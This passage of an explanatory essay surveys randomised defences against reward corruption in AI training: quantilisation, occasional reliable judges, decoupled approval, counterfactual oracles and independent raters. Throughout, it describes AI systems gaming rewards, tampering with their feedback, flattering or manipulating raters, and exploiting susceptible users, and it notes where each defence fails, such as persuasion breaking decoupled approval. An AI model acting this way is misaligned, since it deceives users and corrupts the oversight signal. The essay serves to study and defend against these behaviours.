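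Their remedy builds on Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. The agent finds all the states (situations it can be in) whose observed reward is above some threshold, then picks one at random. If the shower is one of many such states, the agent will probably end up somewhere else.

Their main theorem limits how much reward this can cost. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and at most *q* of the *n* states have a false reward. With the best threshold, $1-\sqrt{q/n}$, the agent's average true reward falls short of the maximum by at most

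$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968, and the theorem assumes that high rewards are common enough for about 32 states to reach it. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise earns at least 0.968. Its average reward is therefore at least about 0.94, a shortfall of at most about 0.06. An agent that maximises observed reward could fall short by nearly 1 here. If 10% of the states are corrupt, the guarantee only limits the shortfall to 0.53.

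The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues have a more general version, but it requires estimating the value of every possible policy, and they say it is impractical.

They note that if the corrupt states were themselves placed at random, randomising the choice "would achieve nothing". The method helps because false rewards tend to be where a maximiser goes. They compare it to a sorting algorithm that shuffles its input first, so that no particular input can reliably slow it down. Noise in the labels instead makes some of the errors random, but leaves the policy free to seek the highest scores.

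In the experiments, an agent moved around a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, an ordinary learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of only 0.01. The quantilising agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good tile, it earned between 0.05 and 0.38. The results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent picks a tile at random once and then stays on it.

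The randomness has to be spread over outcomes rather than actions. Suppose one of 100 actions leads to a good state and the other 99 lead to the same corrupt state, whose observed reward is slightly higher. An agent that chooses actions by softmax, with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward, will spend about 99% of its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states at random, so it picks the good one half the time. The ideal policy in RLHF is a softmax over responses, weighted by the base policy, so sampling its answers does not prevent manipulation. If the base policy has many ways to flatter and few ways to disagree, sampling will mostly produce flattery.

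A developer could adapt quantilisation to a chat model by picking at random from the highest-scoring 1% of the base policy's responses. No response could then become more than 100 times as likely as before, however wrong its score. In the earlier example, the string of symbols that grew from one response in a million to 99.8% of responses would instead appear at most once in 10,000. Best-of-100 selection has the same limit, so a developer who uses it already has this protection. But if 10% of the base policy's responses are flattering, they could fill the entire top 1%, and the user would then always get flattery.

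### Occasional checks by a reliable judge

Correcting common errors requires better information about which answers are good. If reliable judgements are expensive, a developer can use them for only some of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by replacing their flawed checker with an accurate one at regular intervals.

Using the accurate checker once every ten steps repaired most of the damage when the flaw had made accuracy level off too early, leaving only a delay in training. When the flaw had made accuracy collapse, the same frequency only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the accurate checker in one of every two steps.

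This difference makes sense because in the milder case the model eventually learns nothing from the flawed steps, so the accurate steps can improve it with nothing to counteract them. In a collapse, the flawed steps reward a behaviour that produces wrong answers, and one accurate step in ten is too few to outweigh the other nine.

In most runs, the model kept the rewarded behaviour and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. That is a good result if the behaviour is using a harmless word. But if the behaviour is flattery and the judge checks only facts, the model will be accurate and still flatter.

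Egashira and colleagues used a fixed schedule, which probably worked as well as a random one because nothing in the questions showed which checker was in use. Random timing matters when a policy or person could recognise a check and behave well only during the check.

Penalties can make rarer checks sufficient. Consider a model whose honest attempts are right 20% of the time, and an exploit that always gives a wrong answer but always fools the flawed checker. Suppose a reliable judge checks a random share *q* of answers and gives wrong ones a reward of −*P*. An honest attempt then earns more on average than the exploit if

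$$q > \frac{0.8}{1+0.2P}$$

With no penalty, the judge would have to check more than 80% of answers, but checking 29% is enough when *P* = 9. The penalty also applies to honest mistakes, so a model that can decline to answer may learn to decline instead. As the model improves, the exploit becomes easier to deter because honest attempts earn more reward.

These uses of randomness all depend on how well the judge can detect errors. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study tended to run the same simple tests on a program, so having a second evaluator of the same kind check a random sample of programs would catch few of the errors that the first one missed.

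### Asking about an action the policy did not take

Besides its broken sensor, the robot in the shower has the problem that it only gets feedback about the shower while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that it could ask a person in the kitchen what they think of showering. They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can learn about each state from a place known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. In the second case, it uses a majority vote.

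Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turn this into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. One case they consider is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction, and so has an incentive to make the user easier to satisfy. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. It carries out one, and the supervisor gives feedback on the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to that feedback, and doesn't reinforce the action the policy took.

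Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever feedback arrives next. At first it does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved score | Average feedback, ordinary training | Average feedback, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Pressing the button | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

In ordinary training, pressing the button earns the bonus it produces, so it scores higher than work. Under decoupled approval, the agent has pressed the button half the time, whichever action it asks about, so both scores rise by 2.5 and work keeps its correct lead of 1.

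Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds for any policy. Let *k* be the query, δ(*k*) the approval it deserves, *c* the amount that the agent's real action adds to the feedback, and ∇ log π(*k*) the change to the policy's parameters that makes *k* more likely. Because the agent draws *k* and its real action independently, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

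The last factor is always zero, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one and so can't all rise together. The tampering therefore cancels out on average, even if the supervisor doesn't recognise it. In effect, the method turns a systematic error into random noise, which still slows learning but can't be exploited by the policy.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well. However, a version based on the Q-learning algorithm can still end up tampering unless it corrects for how often the agent asks for feedback on each action.

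The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. Persuasion can break this assumption. If pressing the button instead convinced the supervisor that button-pressing was worth 3 points more, it would raise the feedback only on queries about the button. Pressing the button would then average 1.5 points and work would average 1, so training would favour the button. The method also needs supervisors who can judge a proposed action, including its long-term effects, without seeing it carried out.

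Developers could apply decoupled approval to a chat model by sending the user one reply and collecting a rating on another. This would remove the model's incentive to put users in a generous mood, because sending a pleasant reply would raise the ratings of frank and flattering replies alike. But users must read the rated reply to judge it, so its text could still manipulate them, for example through flattery.

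### Scoring answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle", a version of an oracle, which is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally and at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, so the answer can't influence anyone. An automatic system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets a reward of zero, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

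*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result in terms of cause and effect. Events in the world where people read the answer do not affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with invented companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. If people read the prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Consider a company that would earn 6 if nobody read a prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure makes it correct: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people read this.

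When they trained a small neural network this way, its error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. This is a drawback of the design, whose answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. For warnings, though, such answers are what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will turn out false because someone acted on them.

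The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score later, such as what a share price will be in three months. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even though the oracle's answer is hidden. The scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

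These conditions exclude most of what people ask a chatbot. Nobody can say whether they found an explanation helpful without reading it. Learning is also slow because the oracle learns only from erasures, so hiding one answer in 100 yields one training example per 100 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses to plan, so no real answers are lost.

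### Independent raters

Developers can choose who rates a model's responses. In many chat products, the person who writes a prompt also rates the response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models and policies more sycophantic. If raters favour responses that match their own beliefs, someone who asks a question based on a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, while a different rater may not hold the same belief.

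Suppose 20% of people hold some misconception. They prefer an answer that agrees with it over a correction 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If people with the misconception rate the answers to their own questions, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If raters are instead drawn at random from the population, agreement wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, so the reward model learns to favour the correction. Flipping a quarter of the original labels at random would only reduce agreement's share from 80% to 65%, so the reward model would still favour agreement.

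Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture, and they describe a cause of sycophancy that independent raters might not remove. A rater may prefer an answer because it seems kind or supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Independent raters also help less with popular misconceptions. If 70% of people held the one in this example, raters would still prefer the answer that agrees with it 65% of the time.

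Random assignment would also hinder the other manipulators who depend on rating their own conversations. If the developer sent each response to a random rater, an attacker with 1% of the accounts, like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, would cast only about 1% of the votes on responses to his own prompts. He could still vote dishonestly on other responses, but he couldn't choose a subject on which nobody would outvote him.

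The same goes for a policy that singles out susceptible users, as in the earlier therapy example. If random users rated those conversations, most ratings would come from people who prefer a warning. The policy could still recognise who was susceptible, but it would no longer get higher ratings by exploiting them.

Independent raters would have to read strangers' private conversations, and they often can't tell whether advice worked. For example, the person who asked for a program may be the only one who knows whether it ran on their computer.

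### Where the randomness enters

Label flips reduce the advantage gained by manipulation but don't remove it, because they act on a judgement after the manipulation has influenced it. Decoupled approval, erasures and random raters use chance earlier, to decide what a judge sees or who the judge is, so manipulating one thing no longer raises the reward for it. In the button example, the unearned bonus of 5 no longer counts in the button's favour, while useful work still earns the 1 point it deserves. Reliable checks have the same effect for the answers they cover. Quantilisation leaves the false reward in place but makes the agent less likely to act on it. Blurring the decision itself deters people only in strategic classification, because there they still lose something by cheating.
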